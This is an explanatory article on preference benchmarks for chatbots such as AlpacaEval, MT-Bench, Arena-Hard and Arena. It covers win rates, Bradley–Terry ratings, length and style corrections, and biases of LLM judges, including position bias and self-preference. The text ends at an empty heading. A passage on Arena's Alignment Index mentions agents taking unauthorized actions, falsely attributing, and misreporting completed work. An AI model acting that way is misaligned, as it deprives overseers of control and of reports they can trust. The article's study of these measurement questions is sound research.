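# Can a single preference benchmark represent the human preferences that alignment aims at?

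## What is a preference benchmark, and what is it supposed to measure?

A preference benchmark is a test that scores an AI language model by how often judges prefer its answers to another model's answers to the same instructions. The judges may be members of the public, experts or a second language model. Developers use these tests mainly for chatbots, because much of what people want from a chatbot has no single correct answer. Nobody can mark a travel blog post right or wrong, for example, but a reader can usually choose between two of them. The best-known preference benchmarks are AlpacaEval, MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), and researchers often report a higher score on one of them as evidence that a model is "better aligned with human preferences". How strongly a score supports that claim depends on how individual votes are combined into the score and on what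 "aligned" means.

### From one vote to a leaderboard

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, give an example of a single comparison. A user asks two chatbots a multiple-choice question about what happens when the US Federal Reserve buys bonds. Both correctly reply that the money supply will increase. The user then asks for three examples of how this affects daily life. Assistant A produces a numbered list that says three times that the money supply increases. Assistant B writes a short paragraph each on interest rates, inflation and employment. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, judges the answers and picks B as "more helpful, relevant, and detailed".

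Most people would choose B, as GPT-4 did. But B's paragraph on interest rates wrongly warns that the Federal Reserve's bond purchases may make mortgages and car loans more expensive. When a central bank buys bonds, bond prices rise and interest rates fall. GPT-4 still called the answer accurate. Its choice is a pairwise comparison, a judgement of which of two answers to the same instruction is better. B probably deserved to win despite the mistake, but the result records only that B beat A, so it doesn't show the mistake.

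There are two common ways to build a leaderboard from many such results. If every model answers the same instructions, the judge can compare each answer with that of one fixed baseline model. A model's win rate is the share of these comparisons it wins, so 483 wins out of 805 is a win rate of 60%. If visitors to a website instead see changing pairs of models, there is no common opponent, and the organisers need the Bradley–Terry model. This statistical model gives each competitor one rating, chosen so that the gaps between ratings best predict who beats whom. Arena compares it to the Elo ratings of chess players when explaining it to voters.

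In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) ask users to compare answers rather than score them, on the grounds that a large crowd will not share one grading standard. One person may give a seven to an answer that another would give a nine, but both can choose between two answers. Comparison loses some information, though. A slight preference counts the same as an overwhelming one, and one of two poor answers still wins unless the voter presses the button marked "both are bad".

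Human votes are also slow and expensive to collect. Zheng and colleagues needed 58 experts, mostly graduate students, to collect about 3,000 votes on six models. Automatic benchmarks therefore use an LLM judge, a large language model that compares answers in place of people. It receives the instruction and both answers in one prompt and names the better answer, sometimes with reasons. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with the experts about as often as the experts agreed with one another, and automatic benchmarks rely on results like this.

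LLM judges have their own biases, though. The simplest is that swapping the order of two answers can reverse the verdict, so careful testers get a verdict in both orders. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025) did this with GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*. The verdict flipped in 58.3% of cases on the AlpacaEval instructions and 50.7% on those of Arena-Hard. They suspect that many of these pairs were too close to call, in which case the judge was more or less guessing. An average over both orders can still be informative, even though many of the individual verdicts are not.

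### The main benchmarks

| Benchmark | Instructions | Judge | Opponent | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 805, one turn each, mostly open-ended | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | Win rate |
| Arena-Hard | 500, harder and mostly technical | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 (March 2023) | Win rate |
| MT-Bench | 80, two turns each | GPT-4 or human experts | Other models, or none | Win rate, or a mark out of 10 |
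| Arena | Whatever visitors type | The visitors | Another anonymous model | Bradley–Terry rating |

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard work in nearly the same way and differ mostly in their instructions. The table gives the default judge and baselines that Liu and colleagues report, without which a win rate means little. Both baselines are now old. On Arena's public ranking of November 2026, the AlpacaEval baseline stood 284th and the Arena-Hard baseline 307th out of 427 models. Today's leading models presumably beat either baseline on almost every instruction, which makes it hard to tell those models apart.

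MT-Bench fits the definition of a preference benchmark only loosely. It has 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories ranging from roleplay to mathematics, and every question has a follow-up. One question asks for a blog post about a trip to Hawaii, and its follow-up asks for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. Zheng and colleagues ran pairwise comparisons on these questions, but as a cheaper alternative they also had GPT-4 mark each answer out of ten without comparing it to another, and averaged the marks over all 160 turns. MT-Bench still counts as a preference benchmark because the marks are a stand-in for what people would prefer.

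Arena is the only one of the four in which the public both writes the instructions and judges the answers. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models, continues the conversation if neither is clearly better, and votes. The site reveals which models they were only after the vote, according to Arena's *How It Works*. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, opened it in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena. By January 2024, Chiang and colleagues had collected about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users on more than 50 models, with 77% of the conversations in English. The project has since become a company, which changed its name from LMArena to Arena in January 2026.

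By 22 November 2026, Arena's text leaderboard had grown to 9,241,799 votes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with a rating of 1,527, and the top fifteen entries were within 34 points of one another. The two chatbots from the bond example were still listed. Assistant B, Vicuna-13B, ranked 393rd, and Assistant A, LLaMA-13B, ranked 426th, one place from the bottom. Across all its leaderboards, which also cover images, video, code and more, the company had passed 82 million votes by June 2026.

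Even here, the organisers influence what the votes are about. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site began turning a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into two-model contests in March 2026, and started counting those votes in May. The requests in these contests are longer, harder and more often about programming than those behind the older votes. A model's rating can therefore change slightly because the mix of requests has changed.

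### Why knowledge tests were not enough

Before 2023, researchers usually compared language models by giving them exams. The best known, MMLU, consists of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, which a computer can mark instantly. Zheng and colleagues objected that such exams missed what had made chatbots popular. A base model, trained only to continue text, may know a great deal but converse very badly. People strongly prefer the model after it has been trained further on dialogues or human feedback, yet its exam results may hardly change.

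LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B are such a pair. Meta built LLaMA as a base model, and Zheng's group trained it on conversations people had shared online to make Vicuna. Both models could answer the exam question about bonds, but only Vicuna could give a useful answer to the follow-up.

In the group's tests of the smaller, 7B versions of the two models, the base model scored 35.2% on MMLU and 2.74 out of 10 on MT-Bench. Training it on a selected set of about 3,000 conversations raised its MT-Bench score to 5.95 but its MMLU score only to 37.3%, so anyone who looked only at MMLU would have seen little improvement.

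In the same results, training the model on the full collection, some 77 times as much text, raised its MMLU score by another ten points, to 47.1%, but its MT-Bench score only from 5.95 to 6.00. The preference score hardly reflected a large gain on the exam, just as the exam had hardly reflected the change that made the model pleasant to talk to. Three thousand conversations cannot teach a model much about the world, but they can teach it a manner of answering, or in the words of Zheng and colleagues, "a style preferred by GPT-4 (or approximately human)". Some of that manner is real usefulness, as comparing the two answers about bonds shows, but the MT-Bench score does not show how much.

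Zheng and colleagues concluded from this that no single benchmark is enough to determine how good a model is. They recommended adding preference tests to knowledge tests, so a paper that reports only a preference score does not fully follow their advice.

### Two senses of "alignment"

Much confusion about these scores comes from the word "alignment", which AI researchers use in a narrow sense and a broad one.

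Liu and colleagues use "LLM alignment" in a narrow sense, which a footnote defines as the general ability to follow instructions and give helpful, high-quality responses. Their abstract uses a broader sense, in which alignment with human preferences requires a model to be "helpful, honest, safe" and to follow instructions precisely. A reader who skips the footnote could easily mistake a result about helpfulness for one that also covers honesty and safety.

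In the broad sense, an aligned system acts in accord with human values, which includes telling the truth when a falsehood would be better received and refusing to do harm when a user asks for it. (Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether the target should be instructions, preferences, interests or values.) Researchers who study alignment in this sense use tests that are quite different from asking which answer a reader likes better. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), a paper on how models behave when a situation tempts them to misbehave, lists several earlier tests, including TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions that invite a false answer, and MACHIAVELLI, which tests for power-seeking and unethical behaviour in text-based games. Another test, Agent-SafetyBench, places models in 349 simulated environments where they can take actions.

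Zheng and colleagues admit that their work on preference benchmarks "largely neglects safety" and that, even within helpfulness, it combines accuracy, relevance and creativity into a single score. They expected that changing the judge's prompt could extend the method to honesty and harmlessness.

Arena's public statements lean towards the broad sense. Its stated core thesis is that aligning AI with human value requires measuring AI's effect on people in the real world. In *$100M in eight months* (2026), its chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, told users that their votes were "guiding AI towards your values" and compared voting on the site to democracy. Yet in October 2026 the company launched a separate leaderboard, the Alignment Index. Arena says the index is based on sessions in which models carry out tasks as agents, and covers failures such as "unauthorized actions, false attribution,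 and deceptive completion". A separate index would add little if the preference votes already captured such conduct. Arena may have created it partly because agents can do damage that isn't possible in a chat window. But voters who compare two finished answers are also badly placed to notice that a model has overstepped its authority or misreported its work.

### Representing and tracking

A preference score can still be a useful sign of alignment. Every benchmark is a proxy, measured in place of something harder to measure. A proxy represents its target if it covers the target's content, and tracks it if the two rise and fall together.

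A thermometer can track a child's flu without representing it. The flu involves aches, a cough, exhaustion and some risk of complications, and the thermometer measures none of these. But the fever usually rises as the infection takes hold and falls as the child recovers, so a parent can follow the course of the illness from one number.

A measure can also cover nearly everything that matters and still give inconsistent results. Suppose a different relative fills in a long questionnaire about every flu symptom each evening, and some of them are worriers. The questionnaire covers nearly everything that matters about the flu, but its total still varies depending on who filled it in.

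The claim that a preference benchmark represents human preferences needs different evidence from the claim that it tracks them. The first depends on the benchmark's content: which instructions it includes, who judges, and what a judge can see in two answers on a screen. (Angelopoulos also writes that voting lets Arena "represent people", but that is representation as in a parliament, where people get a say. A benchmark could give everyone a vote and still leave out most of what they care about.) Testing the second requires comparing many models. If the models that win more votes are also more truthful and safer on separate tests, the score tracks alignment in the broad sense, even if no voter checked for truth or safety. A score may also track helpfulness closely but honesty hardly at all.

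Tracking also depends on circumstances in a way that representing does not. If a parent gives the feverish child paracetamol, the temperature drops within the hour while the infection continues as before. The thermometer still works, but because the parent has changed the reading directly, it is a poor guide to the infection for the next few hours.

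## What exactly does a win rate estimate?

A model's win rate can change when the instructions, the judges or the opponent change, even if the model stays the same.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, define the win rate of a model m against a baseline b as:

win rate(m, b) = 100 × E[ f(m's answer, b's answer, x) ]

Here x is an instruction, f is the probability that the judge prefers m's answer, and E is the average over instructions. AlpacaEval's judge gives a probability for each pair of answers, not just a verdict. If it gives m a 60% chance on every instruction, m's win rate is 60%, the same as if m had clearly won 60% of the comparisons and clearly lost the rest. A baseline compared with itself always gets 50%.

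AlpacaEval's 805 instructions are a sample, chosen to resemble what people had typed into the web demo of Alpaca, an early chatbot from Stanford. With a sample of that size, chance alone can shift a win rate near 50% by about 3.5 points in either direction. Votes on Arena are also a sample, so Arena publishes a "rank spread" for each model, which runs from the best to the worst rank that the margins of error allow. More instructions or votes would narrow these margins. But the margins cover only random sampling error, so they would be just as narrow if the instructions were of the wrong kind or the judges were the wrong people.

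### The mix of instructions

Suppose model A beats the baseline on 70% of writing tasks and 40% of coding tasks, while model B beats it on 55% of both. Their overall win rates depend on how many of the tasks are writing tasks:

| Share of writing tasks | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 61% | 55% |
| 50% | 55% | 55% |
| 30% | 49% | 55% |

In the first row, A's win rate is 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 40 = 61. A is ahead when most tasks are writing and behind when most are coding. More votes would not show which row is right, because that depends on what the score is for. A publisher and a software company could reasonably choose different rows.

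Arena's mix of prompts is whatever visitors type, after some editing by the organisers. In November 2025 Arena introduced a separate ranking for expert-level prompts, which made up 5.5% of all prompts. If one model's win rate were 20 percentage points higher than another's on those prompts and their win rates were equal on all others, the overall difference would be 1.1 points. A specialist who looked only at the overall score could easily miss a large improvement on expert-level prompts.

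Since July 2025, Arena has kept only a limited number of votes on each of the most frequently repeated prompts, which removes about a tenth of all votes. Limiting them is sensible if the aim is to cover many different uses, but would be a mistake if the aim were to reflect how often people make each request.

### The judges and the opponent

Dubois and colleagues also had three language models judge the same five chatbots against the same GPT-4 Turbo baseline. Mistral Large got a win rate of 32.7% when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge, 28.2% when Claude 3 Opus was, and 45.5% when it judged its own answers. All three judges nevertheless put the chatbots in the same order. So changing the judge may preserve the order even when it changes the win rates, though most of these chatbots had win rates far enough apart that a modest bias could not reorder them.

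Human judges differ from one another, as language models do, and averaging over people who disagree creates other problems. According to Arena's *Product Changelog*, since July 2026 the company has also ranked models using reward models, which are built from its users' past votes and score new answers. Such a ranking estimates what those users would probably have chosen, but a new group of users might choose differently.

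Changing the opponent can even reverse the order. Imagine three models, P, Q and R, and three equally common kinds of task:

| Task | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | P | Q | R |
| Coding | Q | R | P |
| Mathematics | R | P | Q |

P beats Q on writing and mathematics, so it wins two thirds of their comparisons. Similarly, Q wins two thirds of its comparisons with R, and R wins two thirds of its comparisons with P. If Q is the baseline, P gets 67% and R gets 33%, so P looks much better than R. If P is the baseline, R gets 67%, so R looks better than P. This cycle can occur even when the judges agree about every answer, because the models have different strengths.

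### What a rating adds, and what it leaves out

Arena's ratings come from the Bradley–Terry model, in which each competitor has a strength s and the probability that m beats n depends only on the difference between their strengths:

P(m beats n) = 1 / (1 + e^(s(n) − s(m)))

If the strengths are equal, the probability is 50%. If m's strength is greater by 1, it is about 73%. Arena converts the best-fitting strengths into numbers like those of chess ratings, a change it describes as "purely cosmetic". On the chess scale, a lead of D points corresponds to a win probability of 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)):

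| Rating lead | Expected win rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 34 | 55% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

In November 2026, 34 points separated first and fifteenth place on Arena's text leaderboard, which meant voters would choose the leader over the fifteenth model only about 55% of the time. A visitor who tried both on a few questions would probably not notice which was ahead.

The leaderboard's 427 models form 90,951 possible pairs, each with its own win probability. Chiang and colleagues call the full table of these probabilities the win matrix. Bradley–Terry ratings reduce the table to 427 numbers and lose some of the information in it. For P, Q and R, the best-fitting ratings are all equal, so they predict three even contests when each is actually two to one.

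Ratings can also be wrong when preferences don't form a circle. *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) gives an example in which A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, A must beat C about 78% of the time. Real voters might choose A over C only 65% of the time, and then no three ratings could fit all three results.

Zhang and Ranganath's experiments suggest that how much this matters depends on the data. They trained one program to give each answer a single score, as Bradley–Terry requires, and another to look at both answers together. Each had to predict the choices of an artificial judge. On OpenAssistant, a dataset in which people had ranked all the answers to a prompt in one order, the single-score program was slightly more accurate, at 82.8% against 80.5%. On Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless answers, which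 has no such overall ranking, it was less accurate, at 81.4% against 85.2%. These results concern individual answers, not whole models, but they show that a single scale can lose information.

Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that the Bradley–Terry assumption may fail. Their method still gives valid margins of error for the best-fitting ratings when it does, but this doesn't show that the ratings fit well. They also weight the votes so that every pair of models counts equally, which means each model is in effect rated against the whole field. P usually beats Q and R usually loses to it, so adding ten near-copies of Q to the leaderboard would raise P's rating and lower R's, even though neither model had changed.

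### Correcting for length and style

Judges tend to prefer longer answers, and Dubois and colleagues showed how much this can distort a win rate. When they told GPT-4 Turbo, AlpacaEval's baseline model, to "answer with as much detail as possible", its win rate against its ordinary answers was 64.3%. When they told it to be as concise as it could without leaving out anything necessary, its win rate was 22.9%, a difference of over 40 points from changing only the prompt.

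Their solution, the length-controlled win rate, estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. The calculation has three steps.

1. Fit a regression to the judge's choices. It predicts m's chance of winning as logistic(model + length + instruction), where the logistic function turns any number into a probability, and 0 into 50%. The model term is the difference in general quality between m and the baseline. The length term is φ × tanh(d), where d is the difference in length divided by its standard deviation and φ is how strongly length affects m's results. The tanh function levels off, so the difference between long and very long matters little. The instruction term allows for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others.
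2. Set the length term to zero and leave the other two as they are.
3. Predict m's chance of winning on each of the 805 instructions without the length term, and average the results.

For example, suppose that on some instruction the model term is −0.4, the length term is +0.6 and the instruction term is 0. They sum to 0.2, which gives m a 55% chance of winning. Without the length term, the sum is −0.4 and the chance is 40%, so according to the regression, m was favored only because its output was longer.

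After this correction, the baseline scored 41.9% with the concise prompt and 51.6% with the detailed one, a much smaller gap than before. An older version of GPT-4, whose answers were just over half as long as the baseline's, rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and gained 20 places on the leaderboard. A version of a Mistral model that wrote unusually long answers fell from 34.9% to 30.0% and lost eight places.

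The corrected win rate is still a prediction about answers that nobody wrote, and it can be badly wrong. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, keeping only good ones about as long as the baseline's. The ordinary win rate was 3.7%, as expected for mostly useless answers. But the simplest form of the regression attributed the losses to length and produced a corrected win rate of 25.9%. They then added a penalty to limit how much the regression attributed to length, which lowered the figure to 12.2%, still over three times the ordinary win rate.

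Arena makes a similar correction for human votes. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (August 2024), Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added four features to the Bradley–Terry regression: the length of the answers and their numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. They divided the difference in length by the total length of the two answers, so 20 extra tokens (words or parts of words) count for much more in a 40-token answer than in a 520-token one. The regression estimates how much each feature helps an answer win and gives each model a style-controlled rating with those effects removed.

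Length had by far the largest effect of the four. After all four were controlled for, two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, fell below most of the leading models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place on harder prompts.

### Is style a bias or something people want?

These regressions remove some effects that are plainly bias. When Arena began turning ordinary chats into contests in 2026, it found that voters favoured the answer on the left. Nobody wants an answer because it is on the left, so Arena corrects for that too.

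Length is harder to classify. An answer about a medicine may be longer because it mentions a dangerous side effect, and a recipe is easier to follow as a numbered list than as a paragraph. Li and colleagues write that "it's not just what you say, but how you say it", and admit that their correction may remove some real quality. A step-by-step explanation makes the answer to a reasoning question both longer and better, and the regression cannot separate how much each contributes to the win.

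There is fairly good evidence that AlpacaEval's length correction removes more bias than quality. It brought the benchmark's ranking closer to Arena's when Arena did not yet correct for length, so the LLM judge had probably been giving length more weight than human voters did.

That argument doesn't work for Arena, where the human voters are themselves the standard. *Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2025) provides a different kind of evidence. In that study, crowd workers, experts and language models judged answers with deliberate flaws, and they rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Few people would say they prefer a false answer to a short one. More likely, the judges noticed the shortness and missed the error, in which case their ratings were not a good guide to what they wanted.

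It isn't obvious where to stop correcting, though. Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, extended Arena's correction to emoji and emotional tone. But someone may want a warm tone in a reply about a bereavement. In August 2025 Arena made uncorrected ratings the default on its web search leaderboard, because style seemed to affect votes differently there.

Comparing answers "at equal length" is also a problem because many requests have no obvious right length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) makes this point and shows that even the length-controlled win rate of one small model varied between 23% and 29%, depending on how long it was told to make its answers. The paper proposes stating the desired length in the instruction, so that judges can treat length as part of the task.

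Researchers could settle some of this by showing voters the same content in a short and a padded version. Li and colleagues planned randomised trials of this general kind. Until there are good results, it makes sense to publish both the corrected and uncorrected scores. A company choosing a chatbot may care most about the uncorrected score, since its customers will see the answers with all their formatting. A researcher who wants to know whether a new model has become more capable, and not just wordier, should look at the corrected score.

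### Why use a win rate at all?

A win rate depends on many choices, but Zhang and Ranganath prove that any score that uses only preference data and meets two conditions must be a form of win rate.

The setup has four parts: a distribution of prompts, the model being scored, an opponent, and a judge, described by the probability that it prefers one answer to the other. Researchers choose the prompts and the opponent, while the judge's preferences depend on where they collect the votes. A score is any rule that takes these four parts and returns a number.

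The first condition is that the score must respect preferences. In the simplest case, where there is one prompt and the model and its opponent each have one possible answer, the score must go up whenever the judge becomes more likely to prefer the model's answer.

The second condition is that the score must weight prompts and answers by their prevalence, or how often they occur. If 70% of prompts are about writing and 30% are about coding, the overall score must be 70% of the writing score plus 30% of the coding score, as in the example of models A and B. Likewise, an answer that the model or its opponent gives half the time must receive half the weight.

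The proof is short. The first condition fixes the score for every combination of one prompt and two answers. Any real test is a mixture of such combinations, and the second condition requires the score of a mixture to be the weighted average of its parts. The score must therefore be

E[ h(probability that the judge prefers the model's answer) ]

where E averages over the prompts, the model's answers and the opponent's answers, and h is any function that always increases. If h leaves the probability unchanged, this is the ordinary win rate.

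The theorem rules out some measures that researchers use, including ranking accuracy, which is how often a model assigns a higher probability to the better of two stored answers. Ranking accuracy fails the second condition because it doesn't account for how often the model would write each answer. A model could rank the two stored answers correctly and still, when asked the question, almost always write a third, much worse answer.

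The choice of h can change which model ranks higher. Suppose two prompts are equally common. The judge prefers model A's answer to the opponent's with a probability of 60% on both prompts, and model B's with a probability of 99% on the first and 15% on the second. Model A has the higher ordinary win rate, 60% to 57%. But if h converts probabilities to log-odds, which stretch the scale near 0% and 100%, model B has the higher average, 1.43 to 0.41. Zhang and Ranganath show that if the Bradley–Terry model held exactly for individual answers, the same best possible model would result from every choice of h and every opponent. Real models fall short of that ideal, so their order can still depend on h.

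The length-controlled win rate fails the first condition, at least with respect to the original judge. Two answers that the judge likes equally can get different corrected scores because one is longer. One could still interpret the corrected score as an ordinary win rate for an imaginary judge who doesn't care about length. This interpretation is reasonable for Arena's correction, which assumes that style has the same effect for every model. It fits AlpacaEval less well, because AlpacaEval estimates the effect of length separately for each model, as if each had its own imaginary judge.

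Neither condition limits which prompts, opponent or judge a benchmark may use. The proof works for 805 simple English instructions or a million questions from doctors, and for a careless judge or a careful one. Since AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard both report win rates, the theorem supports them equally, even when they disagree about which of two models is better. It applies only to scores based on preferences alone. Checking answers against the facts uses other information, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer a win rate to a test of truthfulness.

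## Can an automatic benchmark stand in for human votes?

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard measure human preferences only if GPT-4 Turbo's choices rank models in roughly the same order as people's choices do. Researchers usually test this by comparing a benchmark's ranking with Arena's, because no other public source has human votes on so many models.

### How to compare two rankings

The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation, ρ. It is 1 if two rankings are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For n models,

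ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's places in the two rankings and Σd² is the sum of the squared differences.

Suppose voters rank five models A, B, C, D, E, and a benchmark ranks them B, A, C, E, D. Four models are one place off, so Σd² = 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. If the benchmark instead ranks them B, C, D, E, A, it keeps B, C, D, and E in the right order but drops A four places, so Σd² = 16 + 4 = 20 and ρ = 0. Because the formula squares the differences, one large error can outweigh several small ones.

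An LLM judge can rank models well even if it often disagrees with people about single answers. Such disagreement is common. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik) tests nine ways of reducing bias on five judges, and the best combination reached only 71.0% agreement. But if people prefer model A's answer to model B's on 60% of instructions, and a judge disagrees with them at random on 30%, the judge will prefer A on 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 30 = 54% of instructions. A's lead shrinks, but with 500 instructions the judge would still put A first about 96 times in 100.

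Errors that all favour the same model are much worse. Suppose a second judge disagrees with people on only 12% of instructions, but always in B's favour, perhaps because B writes longer answers. A's share falls from 60% to 48%, so B wins, and adding more instructions only makes the wrong result look more certain. The second judge agrees with people more often than the first but gets the ranking wrong. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which judges that did well on single comparisons sometimes ranked whole models badly.

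### Why did AlpacaEval's correlation fall?

In 2024, Dubois and colleagues reported that their length correction raised AlpacaEval's correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. If the correlation were still that high, there would be little reason to collect human votes just to rank models.

In November 2025, Liu and colleagues published a comparison of several benchmarks with Arena's April 2025 rankings, using 23 models ranging from the small Gemma 2 2B to Gemini 2.0 Flash. The correlation for length-controlled AlpacaEval was about 0.75.

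| Benchmark | Correlation with Arena, style-controlled | Correlation with Arena, uncorrected | Style-controlled, after adding IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Arena-Hard instructions, GPT-4o as judge | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| AlignEval, GPT-4o's verdicts | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
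| AlignEval, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's verdicts | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| IFEval alone | 0.92 | 0.89 | – |

Part of the drop from 0.98 comes from a change in the Arena ranking used for comparison. Dubois and colleagues worked before Arena began correcting for style, while Liu and colleagues use the style-controlled ranking for their main results. Length-controlled AlpacaEval reached 0.82 against the uncorrected ranking, so the change accounts for less than a third of the drop. The length correction also no longer helped, since the ordinary win rate did slightly better against both versions of Arena's ranking.

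The choice of models probably matters more. A benchmark can easily tell a very weak model from a strong one, so a set that contains both will produce a high correlation even if the benchmark is poor at separating similar models. AlpacaEval ranked the seven models that voters liked least below the other sixteen. Among those sixteen, though, the correlation with votes is only about 0.3 for length-controlled AlpacaEval, compared with about 0.75 for Arena-Hard, based on the scores that Liu and colleagues published. Gemini 1.5 Flash came first on AlpacaEval but ninth with voters, and Llama 3.1 405B came thirteenth on AlpacaEval but fifth with voters. Someone choosing a chatbot usually wants to compare models like these sixteen, so the correlation among them is more relevant than the correlation across all 23.

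Liu and colleagues suggest that their models were stronger than those in earlier studies and therefore harder to rank. Many of AlpacaEval's instructions may also now be too easy to reveal much difference between good models, and its judge was older than almost every model it judged. Arena-Hard used the same judge, but on its more technical instructions one answer is more often clearly better. Developers may also have trained some models in ways that raised their AlpacaEval scores without pleasing voters. Nobody has measured how much each cause contributed, which would require testing the same models with new instructions and a newer judge.

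With 23 models, the margin of error on Arena-Hard's 0.91 runs from roughly 0.79 to 0.96, so small differences between the benchmarks in the table mean little. When critics used an experiment on Arena-Hard to support a claim about Chatbot Arena, Arena's organisers replied that a fixed set of 500 instructions with no human labels was "not representative of Chatbot Arena". They were defending their own leaderboard, but the objection is reasonable. The experiment tested the effect of training on Arena's data, and even if two benchmarks rank existing models similarly, such training could still affect their scores differently.

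### Can an inconsistent judge produce a good ranking?

GPT-4o often reversed its verdict when Liu and colleagues swapped the order of the answers. On AlpacaEval, it did so more often than the 50% expected from random guessing, so guessing on close pairs can't fully explain the reversals there. GPT-4o must often have chosen an answer because of its position.

Yet GPT-4o's verdicts on the Arena-Hard instructions produced a ranking that correlated at 0.91 with Arena's. GPT-4o judged each pair of answers twice, once in each order. When it chose whichever answer came first both times, each model got one win, so the pair didn't affect which model was ahead. The ranking therefore depended on the remaining half or so of the pairs, where GPT-4o chose the same answer in both orders.

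The inconsistency may also depend on how researchers prompt the judge. Liu and colleagues told GPT-4o to name the better answer without any explanation. Soumik measured a position bias of at most 0.04 in five judges, including GPT-4o. The same judges' bias towards certain styles, usually formatted text over plain prose, ranged from 0.10 to 0.76. Swapping the order of the answers does not remove style bias, because each answer keeps its formatting.

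Liu and colleagues used the consistent verdicts to build AlignEval, a benchmark that tests a model as a judge instead of judging its answers. The model reads 2,671 pairs of answers written by other models and picks the better one in each pair. Its score depends on how often it agrees with GPT-4o or, in a second version, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Among 15 models, those that agreed more with GPT-4o on the Arena-Hard instructions also wrote answers that GPT-4o judged better, with a correlation of 0.97. When Liu and colleagues left the contradictory verdicts in, the correlation was only 0.79.

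Testing a new model costs about $20 in judge fees on Arena-Hard but nothing on AlignEval, because AlignEval needs the strong model's verdicts only once. It correlates with human votes about as well as benchmarks that judge the tested model's own answers. However, AlignEval doesn't assess those answers, so a developer could raise a model's score by training it to judge better without improving its answers.

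### A test with no judge at all

IFEval, in the last row of the table, has the most surprising result. It consists of 541 instructions that a computer program can check, such as a request to write more than 400 words. It has no judge and doesn't measure whether anyone would enjoy reading the answer, yet its correlation with Arena's style-controlled ranking was 0.92, slightly higher than Arena-Hard's.

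Liu and colleagues also combined IFEval with each of the other benchmarks by averaging a model's places in the two rankings. Every benchmark's correlation rose when it was combined with IFEval. For length-controlled AlpacaEval, it rose from 0.75 to 0.93, but IFEval alone had reached 0.92, so AlpacaEval added almost nothing. Combining the ordinary AlpacaEval win rate with IFEval gave 0.89, a little worse than IFEval alone. Combining IFEval with either Arena-Hard or AlignEval gave 0.95, though with so few models the gain over IFEval alone could be due to chance.

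IFEval covers very little of what people want from a chatbot, but its scores correlate well with their votes, probably because models that follow exact instructions tend to be good at other things too. A high correlation is therefore weak evidence that a benchmark tests what voters care about.

### Do judges favour their own answers?

A judge may also favour its own answers. In September 2026, Arena reported that LLM judges choose their own responses 70% more often than humans choose those responses. For example, if people chose a model's answers in 40% of contests, a 70% increase would mean that the model chose them in 68%.

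The comparison with humans is important because a strong model should often prefer its own answers, which may be better than the alternatives. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, using tasks with checkable answers. Stronger models preferred their own answers more, mostly because those answers were right, but they still sometimes chose their own answer when it was wrong.

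Even when a judge picks its own wrong answer, it may not be favouring itself, because a judge that can't solve a problem may miss the mistake whoever made it. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026), Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues therefore compared judges' votes on their own errors with their votes on other models' errors. Only 51% of the apparent cases of self-preference remained statistically significant after this comparison.

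That still leaves about half, and studies that use human ratings as the standard also find a bias. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) had nine judges rate more than 5,000 answers that people had also rated. Some judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave their own answers higher ratings than the human ratings could explain. In its advice on auditing LLM judges, Google warns that they may also score related models more highly (Lagonsin, 2026, *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*).

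On AlignEval, the choice of judge can greatly change how one company's models rank. With GPT-4o as the judge, an earlier version of GPT-4o came second and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tenth. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first and GPT-4o tied for seventh. This happened even though the models were not judging their own answers. Related models may have similar standards for a good answer, and AlignEval ranks models higher when their verdicts match the judge's.

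A rank correlation can easily miss this kind of bias. Suppose a benchmark ranks 23 models exactly as voters do, except that it moves the judge's own model from fifth place to first. The correlation is still 0.99. A developer who wants to know whether models are improving in general could ignore the error, but a customer who wants the best model would buy the wrong one. Using judges from several companies would reduce the problem, as long as they don't share the same bias.

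### Predicting votes from exam questions

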